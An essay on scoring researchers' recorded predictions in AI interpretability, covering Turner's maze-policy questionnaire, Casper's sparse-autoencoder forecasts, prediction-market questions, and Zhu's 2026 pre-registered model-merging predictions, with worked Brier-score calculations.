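The questionnaire that offered "something weirder" as an answer was about a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. In early 2023, Alex Turner and two researchers he was mentoring, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, tried to find out what inside the network determined which of these the mouse did.

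Turner had an interest in the answer because he had helped to develop shard theory, which holds that training gives a network several goals that become active in different situations, most strongly in situations like those where the network earned its rewards. The rival view is that a network learns one objective and plans how to reach it in every situation.

### Why the team recorded its predictions

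Each team member wrote down predictions separately during the project. Around the start of March 2023, the team had finished a first phase of experiments but had published nothing. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, then posted a questionnaire for the public in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*.

Turner recorded predictions mainly to guard against hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was and to remember their earlier expectations as more accurate than they were. Turner wanted a record of which results the team had foreseen and which surprised them. He also tried to lessen the stigma of wrong predictions by writing that nobody should think worse of someone who predicted wrongly than of someone who didn't predict at all.

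A second concern was publication bias. Readers of a paper can usually guess that the method worked, because researchers are less likely to share null results. Turner promised to publish the results even if they were unimpressive or did not confirm his hunches, and asked respondents to draw no conclusions from his posting. But he wrote the questions after the first experiments, so respondents could still have inferred something from the wording. He later told a commenter that he had included some questions without having answers, "so it wouldn't be obvious what exactly we had found".

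The questionnaire asked only for the overall credence. One reader suggested that people should also write down beforehand what they would expect if a given assumption held and if it didn't, which amounts to stating P(R | H) and P(R | not H). Otherwise, someone whose prediction fails can blame whichever assumption they care about least.

### The questions and five answer sheets

The network has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Information about a part of the maze therefore stays in roughly the corresponding part of the network's internal grids. A layer about halfway through has 128 of these grids, called channels, each 16 by 16, for a total of 32,768 activations. Many of the questions were about this layer. One was whether a linear probe there would recover the cheese's coordinates with over 70% accuracy.

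Other questions had several thresholds. Respondents gave the probability that the team could patch activations to make the mouse reach the cheese at least 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, without reducing its visits to the top-right corner by more than a quarter. One respondent answered 92%, 85%, 70% and 55%, which implies an 8% chance that the best achievable reduction is under 50%, a 7% chance that it is between 50% and 70%, and so on. These answers are much more informative than a single yes or no.

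The format also confused people. A similar question asked for the probability that at least 25% of the time, at least 50%, and so on up to 99.5%, the network chooses the move that leads to the position it rates highest. Another respondent answered 30%, 45%, 20%, 4% and 1%. "At least 50%" can't be more probable than "at least 25%", and the five numbers add up to 100%, so this person had evidently given a probability for each separate range. The same person explicitly used cumulative probabilities on another question with thresholds, so anyone scoring the answers would have to work out which kind of probability each one used.

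Three alternative hypotheses about the network's goals were given credences that had to sum to 1. The first was that the network has a "single mesa objective" (a goal of its own, distinct from the reward used in training) and plans over it "in some reasonable sense". The second was that it has several context-dependent goals, and the third was that it has something weirder than either.

Five people answered most of the questions in public comments. The table gives some of their credences.

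| Claim | Respondent 1 | Respondent 2 | Respondent 3 | Respondent 4 | Respondent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe exceeds 70% accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Some influences on decisions are stored in an obviously interpretable way | 65% | 99% or 15% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| The team will conclude that there is a cheese sub-policy and a corner sub-policy | 65% | declined | 60% | 70% | 85% |
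| Editing at most 0.01% of activations can send the mouse to a range of places | 15% | 35% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| Single objective | 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Several contextual goals | 40% | declined | 20% | 60% | 15% |
| Something weirder | 50% | 99% | 70% | 30% | 5% |

Three of the five respondents put at least half their credence on the catch-all hypothesis, as Nanda recommends for exploration. Respondent 1 had talked to the team about its results but tried to answer as if this hadn't happened. They favoured the catch-all because "models are kinda cursed" and their prior was always against people finding the clean structure, even if it was there.

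### Scoring the sheets

The first results appeared on 11 March in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which described two ways of changing the mouse's behaviour. In the first, the team recorded the activations with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted it as the mouse moved through the maze, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. Grietzer then looked through the affected channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was. When the team set a single activation in that channel to a large positive value, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze.

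In October, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) added measurements to those in the March post. The researchers had found eleven channels by eye that track the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner. It changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

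These findings nearly settle the question about interpretable influences, since Turner's own example was an activation that shows where the mouse is "trying" to go. If the claim counts as true, respondents 3 and 5 get a Brier score of 0.01, respondent 1 gets 0.12 and respondent 4 gets 0.25. However, a commenter on the March results asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing this belief is one way to change the motivation. Respondent 2 had anticipated the problem and gave two answers, 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted and 15% if the influence had to appear near the output.

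The three accounts of the network's goals are harder to score. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues multiple, context-dependent goals, which is the second account nearly word for word. But in March the team had written that the goals were richer than getting cheese and going to the top-right region, and that they had been wrong to dismiss as exceptions the mazes where the mouse did neither. Someone could reasonably call that "something weirder". The squared errors for the three accounts add up to a score between 0 and 2, and giving each account a probability of one third scores 0.67.

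| | Score if "several goals" is true | Score if "something weirder" is true |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Respondent 3 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Respondent 4 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Respondent 5 | 1.37 | 1.57 |

Respondent 5 does badly either way because they put 80% on a single objective. Respondents 3 and 4 swap ranks depending on who judges. Respondent 2's 99% on "something weirder" would be almost the worst possible answer under one judgment and almost perfect under the other.

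The editing question is also hard to resolve, even though it contains numerical thresholds. One activation is 0.003% of the 32,768 in the layer, so a single edit is well within the strictest limit of 0.01%. But the question also required the edit to succeed in at least 75% of mazes for "a range of" destinations, and Mini and colleagues describe the control as only partial. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step of moving along the direct path to the target was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At 0.695 per step, the mouse has about a 3% chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move, although it may still arrive after a detour. These numbers don't give the share of mazes in which the edit succeeded. If the answer is yes, respondent 3 has the best score of the five (0.36) and respondent 5 the worst (0.98). If it is no,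 the order is reversed.

Another commenter had made a more precise prediction, with 75% confidence, that the team would find no edit to under 10% of the activations that got the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. When the commenter asked for the result, Turner estimated, without running the statistics, that editing about eleven activations would succeed around 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. He didn't say how large the mazes were. If his estimates are right, the prediction failed for the top left and held for the bottom right, and the word "or" makes it unclear which result counts.

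Several questions can't be scored at all:

- **The probe.** The team announced work on linear probes in March, but neither publication gives an accuracy. Since eleven channels in that very layer visibly track the cheese, a good probe seems likely. "70% accuracy" could still mean the exact square, each coordinate separately or a position within some tolerance.
- **Patching away the cheese-seeking.** The question was about how often the mouse reaches the cheese and the corner. The team instead reported how the cheese vector changed the probability of the first move at the fork. Turner also decided in April that "patch" had been the wrong word for adding or subtracting a vector, so a strict reader could say that the cheese vector doesn't qualify.
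- **Retraining.** Respondents estimated whether a little further training would turn the network into a pure cheese-seeker. The team published no such experiment.
- **Agreement with the network's own ratings.** Mini had worked on this too, but the results appear in neither publication.

Turner's decoys may account for some of these gaps. Hiding the results from respondents was a reasonable aim, but he could have identified the decoys afterwards or run the missing experiments. Because he did neither, people spent time on questions without learning how well they had answered them.

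### Questions that the authors settle themselves

Two questions began "We will conclude that". One was about the two sub-policies, and the other was whether further training is more promising than editing for making the network more or less likely to seek cheese. Respondent 2 answered both with "conclude what you want". Respondent 1 asked what "more promising" and "we will conclude" meant.

Asking what the team concluded makes the question answerable, even though nobody can say exactly what it takes for a network to contain a sub-policy that "roughly pursues cheese". The drawback is that respondents have to forecast the team's judgement as well as the network. In an invented example, a respondent gives 50% to the claim that the two sub-policies exist. They think the team has a 95% chance of concluding that the sub-policies exist if they do, and a 60% chance if they don't, because the team's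 theory, shard theory, favours the idea. The respondent's correct forecast is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.775, or 77.5%, although they give the claim itself only 50%.

The team's conclusion about the network's goals was unclear. In March they wrote that the goals are "not some combination" of getting cheese and going to the top-right region, but in the same passage they said they still believed in some kind of top-right goal. By October they were describing these goals as at least two distinct objectives that the network can pursue. The question asked about "at least two" sub-policies that "roughly" fit, so yes is the fairer answer, and the four people who gave a number would score between 0.02 and 0.16. The team never stated a conclusion on the question about further training. They showed that editing can work but didn't compare it with further training.

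The phrase "in some reasonable sense" creates a different difficulty, because a determined defender of the single objective can keep looking for such a sense. Grietzer and Turner themselves sketched one possibility, in which the mouse gets some value on every turn for being near the top right, gets a fixed value for the cheese, doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game, and cares less about later rewards. One objective might then explain the best-supported features of its behaviour. They doubted that this explanation would match the data in detail, but they had not yet checked. A question that named a test, such as whether any objective of a stated form predicts the mouse's choices better than the team's regression, would have allowed the evidence to count against either side.

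### The four suspected influences

An appendix to the questionnaire asked about behaviour, which was easier to check because the team could run thousands of mazes. In March, Turner and colleagues reported four properties of a maze that helped to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese. The mouse was more likely to get it if the fork was fewer steps from the cheese, if the fork was closer to the cheese in a straight line, if the cheese was closer to the top-right corner, and, contrary to their expectation, if the fork was farther from that corner. A regression on these four properties was right for 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese.

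A reader warned that the distances were correlated, which can make even the sign of a regression coefficient misleading. So in April, Grietzer and Turner ran a more thorough analysis on 5,239 mazes with a suitable fork. They repeated the regression with different subsets of the variables and looked for effects that kept their sign. They found strong evidence for two influences, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The evidence for the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was weak, and they dropped the fourth as a statistical artefact. The regression on the remaining three was right 82.4% of the time, against a baseline of 71.4%.

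The weakly supported influence, straight-line distance to the cheese, mattered most for shard theory. A mouse that plans a route and prefers earlier rewards should respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not the distance through the walls. Testing for this effect was the only behavioural experiment Turner had proposed before the project began, and in March the team counted the effect as something they had predicted using shard theory. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, however, leaving this distance out of the regression did not reduce accuracy, so a prediction that would have counted as a success in March was closer to undecided by late April.

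Respondent 3 filled in the appendix and gave credences for ten distances. The four distances from the cheese to the top-right corner or region and the two from the fork to the cheese got more than 50%. The four from the fork to the top right got 40% or less. When Mini and colleagues tested each distance on its own, exactly the six that the respondent had put above 50% beat the baseline. On that basis, the respondent's score is an excellent 0.08.

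But the question asked about the effect of each distance "controlling for the other factors on the list". If only the three influences that survived the April analysis count as true, the same ten probabilities score 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% throughout. Most of the penalty comes from the 92%, 82% and 80% that the respondent gave to three measures of how close the cheese is to the top right. A fourth, nearly identical measure survived the analysis. The respondent understood the mouse's behavior rather well, so a poor score would mainly reflect how a regression divides an effect among near-duplicate measures.

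### The predictions that the team didn't score

Turner had promised to post the team's own answers in a retrospective, and in March the team again said it would review its predictions, but no such review seems to have followed. The team also did not record a prediction before one of its most striking experiments. Turner had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, and "in a fit of passion" he tried it at once. This is a natural weakness of recording predictions during exploration, since people don't want to delay the experiments that excite them most.

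Turner published three credences from early in the project. They were about the general technique behind the cheese vector, which is to change a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting activations.

| Claim | Early in the project | 4 March | 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as a more elaborate edit from earlier work | 70% | 40% | 60% |
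| It can quickly remove or modify a language model's values without further training | 60% | 35% | 65% |

By 4 March Turner had lowered all three probabilities. He lowered the first and third because a few similar vectors had failed on the maze network, and the second because he had realised that the buzzsaw targeted by the earlier edit moves around in the image. Five days later he raised all three after further results. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model with an amplified internal feature that made it keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner returned to the March post to claim credit for having been "extremely prescient", recalling that he had given a 60% probability to the technique being a big deal for language models.

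The published record supports part of this. He saw the possibility early, after looking at a few mazes, and gave it a probability. But he originally claimed only that the technique could quickly remove or modify a model's values, and he added that whether it would work well, deeply or reliably was a separate question. He also lowered his credence to 35% before raising it again. If the claim counts as true, his three successive credences score 0.16, 0.42 and 0.12, and a single success at 60% is modest evidence of foresight. Looking back, he didn't mention the other two claims. Hindsight bias is a plausible explanation for the change in wording, which readers can notice only because he published the original.

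### Competing predictions and offers to bet

A critic of the April analysis thought the maze network was too limited to support conclusions about more capable agents. The critic predicted that a stronger learning algorithm, DreamerV3, would produce a mouse that found the cheese more often in test mazes, perhaps always, and offered to bet on it. Turner replied that he would be "somewhat surprised" by a success rate over 90% and "very surprised" by one over 99%, and offered to study the algorithm and quote odds if the two disagreed enough. The critic then offered to bet at even odds on a rate over 90%, and gave odds on a rate over 99% that implied a probability of 20%.

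It is hard to tell from this how far they disagreed. They nearly agreed about the 99% threshold if "very surprised" means 15%, but disagreed widely if it means 2%. The critic also offered a small bounty to anyone who would run the experiment, but the exchange ended without a bet or a result. The critic had more success with a narrower prediction, that a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15-by-15 block would reach the cheese in over 95% of test mazes. Langosco and colleagues had already measured this, so Turner could reply "Nice prediction!" based on their graph.

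Their larger disagreement was about whether the single-objective view predicts behaviour better than shard theory as agents become more capable. Turner was willing to bet on that too, but neither proposed a test that would decide it. Even the channels that made the maze network easy to steer may be particular to that network. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study that builds on this work, found no such specialised channels in an agent with several targets.

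## Stephen Casper's scored predictions about sparse autoencoders

Unlike Turner, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, scored his own predictions the same month he made them. On 5 May 2024, he gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic might do in its next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The paper, which presented the research behind Golden Gate Claude, came out later that month. The same day, Casper (2024) counted in *EIS XIII* which of the ten had happened.

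These are forecasts about a research programme, not credences in mechanisms, since none is about what a feature stands for or how Claude computes anything. Each number combines the chances that Anthropic's team would try something, that it would work, and that the result would be in this paper. Casper gave a short reason for each, and a later prediction-market question, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, reproduces them all. For example, he thought that somebody should try adversarial training on an SAE's features and that Anthropic was interested, but he doubted that anyone there was working on it. We can therefore infer little from his 10% about whether he expected the method to work, or from the method's absence from the paper about whether it does.

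The table lists the ten predictions with Casper's verdicts. The last two columns show the points he gave the paper for each prediction and the squared error used to calculate a Brier score.

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Points for the paper | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People look at the inputs that activate features and judge whether they seem coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
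| 2. The team turns hand-picked features up or down to test what they do | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3. A hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4. Fine-tuning a model through its SAE beats standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5. Running a model through its SAE removes harmful abilities that it didn't show in the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.04 |
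| 6. Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 7. Finding and fixing a new bug that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 8. Detecting unusual inputs with an SAE, without examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 9. Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10. Making arbitrary edits to the model instead of hand-picked ones | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
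| Total | 374% | 3 of 10 | −0.74 | 0.2226 |

### Good forecasts and a disappointing paper

Casper noted that everything he had given a probability above 50% happened and everything he had put below 50% did not. He still thought the paper had underperformed, and he scored it to show this. For each prediction with probability p, the paper earned 1 − p points if Anthropic had done what it described and −p points if not.

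Let y be 1 for something Anthropic did and 0 for something it did not do. Both cases of the rule then reduce to y − p, and the total is

Σ (y − p) = Σ y − Σ p = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The probabilities add up to the number of achievements Casper expected on average. His score is therefore the actual number of achievements minus this sum, and the paper fell short by about three quarters of an achievement. One reader of *EIS XIII* compared this to a share price, which can fall after a profitable quarter if investors had expected a larger profit.

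The rule would be useless for scoring a forecaster. Someone whose real credence is p and who states q expects

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

This is linear in q and highest when q is 0, so the rule is not proper. A forecaster who wanted a high total would say 0% to everything and earn 3 points here. Rewarding totals close to zero wouldn't help, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Someone who gave the first three predictions 0% and the other seven 43% each would get a total of almost exactly zero, but a Brier score of 0.43. Casper used the rule only to judge the paper, which is sensible.

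The Brier score of his ten predictions is 0.2226/10, or about 0.022, while always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The Brier score and the paper's total differ so much because of how they treat the seven predictions that failed. Casper gave these an average probability of only 14%. The Brier score squares each probability, so together they add only 0.018 to it. In the paper's total, the same probabilities add up to exactly one expected achievement, so the paper lost a full point when none of them happened. The first three predictions could earn back at most 0.26, so Anthropic could meet Casper's expectations only by doing at least one thing he considered unlikely.

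A shortfall of 0.74 is also unremarkable given his own probabilities. If the ten events were independent, the combination of outcomes that occurred was the most likely one, with a 25% chance. The chance of three or fewer achievements, and so of a negative total, was 43%. Casper wrote that he was beginning to wonder whether Anthropic's approach to interpretability was better explained by "safety washing" (presenting research as safety work for the sake of appearances) than by practical safety work. The score gives that suspicion very little support. His stronger evidence was that Anthropic had shown selected examples without comparing SAEs with other methods on a practical task. Another reader made the same complaint and said Anthropic could have used standard benchmarks to test whether changing the features linked to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) made the model less sycophantic.

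The paper's total also depends heavily on the sixth prediction, which was about finding and fixing a harmful behaviour. Casper counted Anthropic's work on safety-relevant features as a proof of concept, which satisfied the third prediction. He didn't count it as fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic had not shown that its method was competitive. The sixth prediction did not include that requirement, though in May Casper had mentioned in his reasons for it that the result would need to be competitive to be useful. A reader asked whether Anthropic's experiments in steering the model with features didn't already count as a practical task. Casper answered that the team had picked the edits to suit the method and had not compared them with a baseline, though he granted that a fair comparison would be difficult.

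If Casper had accepted the sixth prediction as true, the paper's total would have risen by one point to +0.26, which is better than expected, and his Brier score would have worsened from 0.022 to 0.072. His strict reading therefore lowered the paper's score and improved that of its critic. It was probably the right reading, given the reasons he had published beforehand, but a second judge would have made the result more convincing.

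### How the choice of questions affects both scores

Casper chose the ten questions himself. He said in May that he expected the first three results because they had already happened in the interpretability literature, and that Anthropic was less likely to show SAEs competing with other techniques. A crude rule based on that remark, giving 90% to anything researchers had done before and 10% to everything else, would have had a Brier score of 0.01, better than Casper's 0.022, even though it makes no distinctions within either group. His score therefore supports his general view of the field in early 2024, but it isn't evidence that he could distinguish results with a 5% chance from those with a 25% chance.

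More questions of the same kind would have pushed the two scores further apart. If Casper had added twenty unlikely achievements at 5% each and none had happened, the paper's total would have dropped to −1.74 and his Brier score would have improved to 0.009, with no change in the paper or in his knowledge. Anyone using such a list to judge research should therefore ask somebody else to help choose the questions, or at least compare the total with how much it would vary by chance. For Casper's ten predictions, the standard deviation of the total is about 1.0 if the predictions are independent.

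A list of predictions also omits whatever its writer didn't think of or didn't value. One reader argued that it was important to learn whether SAEs scale to large models, since people could reasonably have expected them to work either better or worse there. Anthropic's paper provided considerable evidence on that question but got no credit for it under any of Casper's ten predictions. If he had included it at 85%, success would have added only 0.15 to the total, because the rule gives less credit for results he thought likely. Casper didn't regard SAE research as misguided, and he called the experiments brilliant. His total measures progress towards the practical uses he had in mind, so readers who cared more about the basic science could accept all his verdicts without sharing his disappointment.

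### The second set and the next paper

In October 2024 Casper published eight new predictions. They covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together, because he didn't know enough about what was happening inside each company to distinguish between them. This time every prediction explicitly required SAEs, or a similar method, to be competitive with suitable alternatives. The table pairs each one with the closest prediction from May.

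| Achievement, in competition with other methods | May 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a harmful behaviour represented in the SAE's training data | 25% | 60% |
| Finding new inputs that make the model misbehave | none | 20% |
| Detecting anomalies | 15% | 20% |
| Fixing a harmful behaviour that was not in the training data | 5% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning the model through the SAE | 20% | 15% |
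| Making arbitrary edits | 5% | 15% |
| Attacking the SAE's features, or training the model to withstand such attacks | 10% | 10% |
| Making the model robust against harmful behaviours absent from the training data | 20% | 10% |

For the seven achievements that appear in both columns, the expected number rose from 1.00 to 1.45, although Anthropic had achieved none of them in May. Promising demonstrations from several groups also gave Casper reason for optimism. He was especially impressed by a project in which Sam Marks and colleagues used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a small model. He stressed that he was predicting what would happen, and that nearly all eight things might well be possible.

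Casper promised to score the predictions the same way once the next SAE paper from any of the three companies came out. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that this was a fragile criterion. If his colleagues had a good result on any one of the eight items, they would probably write a paper about that item alone. They might also write about the basic science of SAEs, or report negative results. He concluded that the eight probabilities should add up to well under 100%, whereas Casper's added up to 165%. Casper replied that he did expect about 1.65 of the achievements in one paper, but he partly conceded the point and promised not to complain much about a paper that did one thing really well.

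A total above 100% is coherent because one paper can contain several achievements. But Shah was right that the total depends on how researchers divide up their work. If a team has 1.65 achievements' worth of results and publishes them in three papers, the average is 0.55 per paper. Even someone who judged the research perfectly would then overestimate the next paper by more than one achievement, only because the team had split up its results.

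Shah recommended predicting what would happen by a given date. Another commenter agreed and pointed out a second weakness in predictions tied to an event. If you predict that the next major model will score 90% on a test without saying when that model will appear, you commit to very little. The commenter added that this had mattered less in May, when everyone knew that Anthropic was about to publish and it was clear which paper "the next paper" meant.

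Probabilities per paper and per year are hard to compare unless one knows how often papers appear. An achievement with a 15% chance of being in any given paper has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in four papers, if the papers are independent. A forecaster who switches from per-paper to dated predictions therefore also has to estimate how often papers will appear. But a dated prediction can be scored at its deadline whether or not anybody publishes, and a laboratory can't change the result by splitting a paper in two.

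Casper was instead concerned that the eight events were not independent. Dependence doesn't change the expected total, which is the sum of the events' probabilities however they are related. But it can make a large shortfall more likely, for example if SAEs turn out to be worse than rival methods in general.

Casper doesn't appear to have scored this second set. In March 2025, Shah's colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results, one of the possibilities Shah had mentioned. A paper with none of the eight achievements would have earned a total of −1.65 and given Casper a Brier score of 0.066. Assigning 20% to all eight would have given a better score, 0.04, though 0.066 still looks good. His 60% for fixing a known harmful behaviour would account for more than two thirds of his Brier score.

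### Two public questions with deadlines

The question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, fits Shah's advice about dates. Traders bet on whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of Casper's original ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The question's creator considered the first three done, so researchers had to accomplish at least five of the other seven for the question to resolve yes.

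At one point, Manifold's question stood at 16% with 15 people trading, which was surprisingly high. If the seven remaining items were independent and equally likely, each would have needed a chance of about 45% to give a 16% chance that five or more would succeed. Casper's probabilities for the single paper implied a chance of less than one in a thousand. A much higher figure was reasonable for the market, because its question covered a year of work by every laboratory and because success on one item would have made the others more likely. Still, with so few people trading for play money, the price is weak evidence of what well-informed people believed.

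When the deadline passed, the creator presumed that the answer was no, allowed a few days for objections, and resolved the question as NO on 2 June. The deadline made the question easy to close, but nobody had to check the seven items individually, and the answer would have been NO whether researchers had accomplished none of them or four. Seven separate questions would have been more informative, though each would have needed someone to judge whether an SAE method had beaten its rivals.

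Neel Nanda asked on Metaculus, a forecasting site, whether someone would use SAEs or a similar method on a downstream task (a practical job beyond describing the network) and beat the baselines within a year. In October 2024 the forecast stood at 63%. Casper praised the question's ground rules, called the number surprisingly low and said he would bet on yes. He inferred from public hints that Nanda's team was working on such applications.

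Casper gave no probability for this question, but his second set of predictions suggests one. If its eight items were independent, the chance that the next paper would contain at least one competitive success was 87%. If the other seven could succeed only alongside the first, the chance was 60%. Whether the Metaculus question resolved yes or no, a single result would be modest evidence about who had judged better. A forecaster at 87% scores 0.02 on a yes and 0.76 on a no, while one at 63% scores 0.14 and 0.40.

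Research published during that year was mostly discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs on probing under difficult conditions, such as scarce or unbalanced data, and found no consistent advantage over simple baselines. Nanda, a co-author, recalled in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team had spent the first half of 2024 improving mediocre measures of SAE quality and that he had learned little from it. That changed when the team began to ask whether the technique was useful.

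Despite these failures, the Metaculus question could still have settled as yes, since one convincing success would have been enough. But people disagreed about what would be convincing. Marks, who works at Anthropic, discussed the March 2025 results with the DeepMind researchers. One of them said that attempts at several tasks had failed, including unlearning (removing knowledge or abilities from a model), and that the few successes seemed niche and contrived or were only about discovery. Marks answered that some of the experiments hadn't tested SAEs fairly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might give no advantage to a probe that uses a small number of its features.

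Marks also pointed out that someone may later find a better baseline, which is a problem for any question about beating baselines. This happened with the gender-bias result that had impressed Casper. Researchers later discovered that deleting gendered words from the text worked well on the same task. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that his method would work on harder ones, but he still saw value in it because it needs no examples labelled by gender. A question about beating baselines could have settled as yes if it closed before anyone tried deleting the words, and as no if it closed a few months later. To avoid this, the question writer can name the baselines in advance, at the risk of naming weak ones.

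By 2026 the argument had shifted towards what SAEs are good for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, when it described in its Transformer Circuits Thread a version that summarises a whole conversation turn instead of a single token.

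## Papers of 2026 that fixed their predictions before the data

In 2026 several interpretability researchers published papers in which they fixed their predictions before collecting the data and reported how each prediction turned out. Most set pass marks, such as a ratio above 1.3, without stating how likely they thought a pass was. Chencheng Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, gave both pass marks and probabilities, so readers can score Zhu's judgement as well as check the hypotheses.

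### Zhu's question and fourteen predictions

Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on one task, changes its weights slightly. If one copy of a model learns to write code and another learns to answer safely, researchers can add both changes to the original weights, and the merged model often has both skills. Sometimes it performs badly instead. Researchers often look for the cause in interference between the two changes inside the network. Let h₀ be the activations at some layer of the original model, h_A and h_B those of the two fine-tuned models, and h_AB those of the merged model. The interference at that layer is

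I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀

The interference is zero if the effects of the two changes simply add up. Zhu tested whether it affects how well a merged model works and found that it had very little effect where merging failed badly. When Zhu merged six tasks at high strength, the average score on code problems fell from about 0.91 to 0.42. Erasing all the interference at the last layer tested left the score unchanged in each of three repetitions. Zhu concluded that the weight changes themselves cause the collapse and that the interference only accompanies it.

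The original study covered merges of two tasks, mainly code with safety and code with maths, and Zhu froze fourteen predictions for it. Some are about "new" interference, which starts in a layer instead of coming from earlier ones. Others are about "expressed" interference, which shows up in the model's output. The table gives the predictions in plainer words.

| | Prediction | Prior | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
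| 1 | Layers create more new interference in the code and safety merge than in the code and maths merge | 70% | Held |
| 2 | They create 1.3 to 2.0 times as much | 70% | Failed (1.02 to 1.15 times) |
| 3 | On maths prompts the difference is less than half as large as on code prompts, but still positive | "high" | Held |
| 4 | Layers create over 1.5 times as much new interference on raw prompts as on prompts in an instruction template | 60% | Failed (the reverse happened) |
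| 5 | New interference makes up 4% to 8% of the total | "high" | Split (12.6% on average) |
| 6 | New interference lines up with a related measure in a stated pattern across layers | "high" | Split (right shape, far more variation) |
| 7 | All numerical checks pass | "high" | Held (1,296 of 1,296) |
| 8 | Erasing the interference reduces expressed interference more than equally large changes in other directions | 65% | Held |
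| 9 | Erasing it has a much larger effect on raw prompts than on template prompts | 55% | Held (13 times) |
| 10 | The effect is over 1.3 times as large for code and safety as for code and maths | 50% | Held (14 to 337 times) |
| 11 | No existing measure distinguishes the task pairs or the prompt formats | 70% | Split (one measure ordered the pairs, none the formats) |
| 12 | At least one of three new measures, based on direction, predicts interference in unseen pairs | 45% | Failed (none did) |
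| 13 | Task pairs with extreme geometry create about as much new interference as the others | 60% | Held |
| 14 | A measure of interaction is over twice as large where the two tasks have unequal strengths | 55% | Failed (at most 1.37 times) |

Seven predictions held, four failed, and Zhu marked three as split.

### Scoring the nine clear cases

Nine of the predictions have a numerical prior and a clear outcome. Their average prior is 58.9%, and five of the nine held (55.6%), so Zhu looks well calibrated on average. The Brier score (mean squared error) is 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

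Zhu gained so little over that fallback because the priors were barely higher for predictions that held (60% on average) than for those that failed (57.5%). Three of the five predictions at 60% or above held, as did two of the four below 60%. With this grouping, resolution is only 0.002, compared with an uncertainty term of 0.247.

The Brier score is high partly because all nine priors lie between 45% and 70%. A perfectly calibrated person with the same priors would expect a score of 0.236. Zhu would have scored much better by testing only near-certainties, but the experiments would have been less informative. Nine results are also too few to establish good calibration, since five successes out of nine are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%.

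The first two priors don't fit together well. If the ratio is between 1.3 and 2.0, the difference almost certainly has the predicted direction, so giving 70% to both claims left almost no probability for the result Zhu measured, a difference in the predicted direction but smaller than 1.3 times. Perhaps Zhu meant the second 70% to apply only if the direction was right. The probability of both would then be 49%, and scoring the second prediction at that value would improve the total from 0.242 to 0.214.

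The second prediction failed because of rounding errors. Zhu had made the measurements in a low-precision number format, and a later check showed that rounding accounted for 75% to 90% of the new interference. With more precise arithmetic, the ratio was 1.81 to 1.90, inside the predicted range. Zhu left the verdict at "failed", which is correct for a forecast of what the planned measurement would show. As a credence about the network, the prediction was better than its score. Counting it as a success would have lowered the Brier score to 0.198. The rounding errors also helped prediction 13, because they made all task pairs look alike, as Zhu had forecast.

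### "Split" and "high"

Of the predictions with split outcomes, only prediction 11 had a numerical prior. The Brier score for ten predictions is 0.227 if it counts as held and 0.267 if it counts as failed. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so whether Zhu did better or worse than that depends on how prediction 11 is judged.

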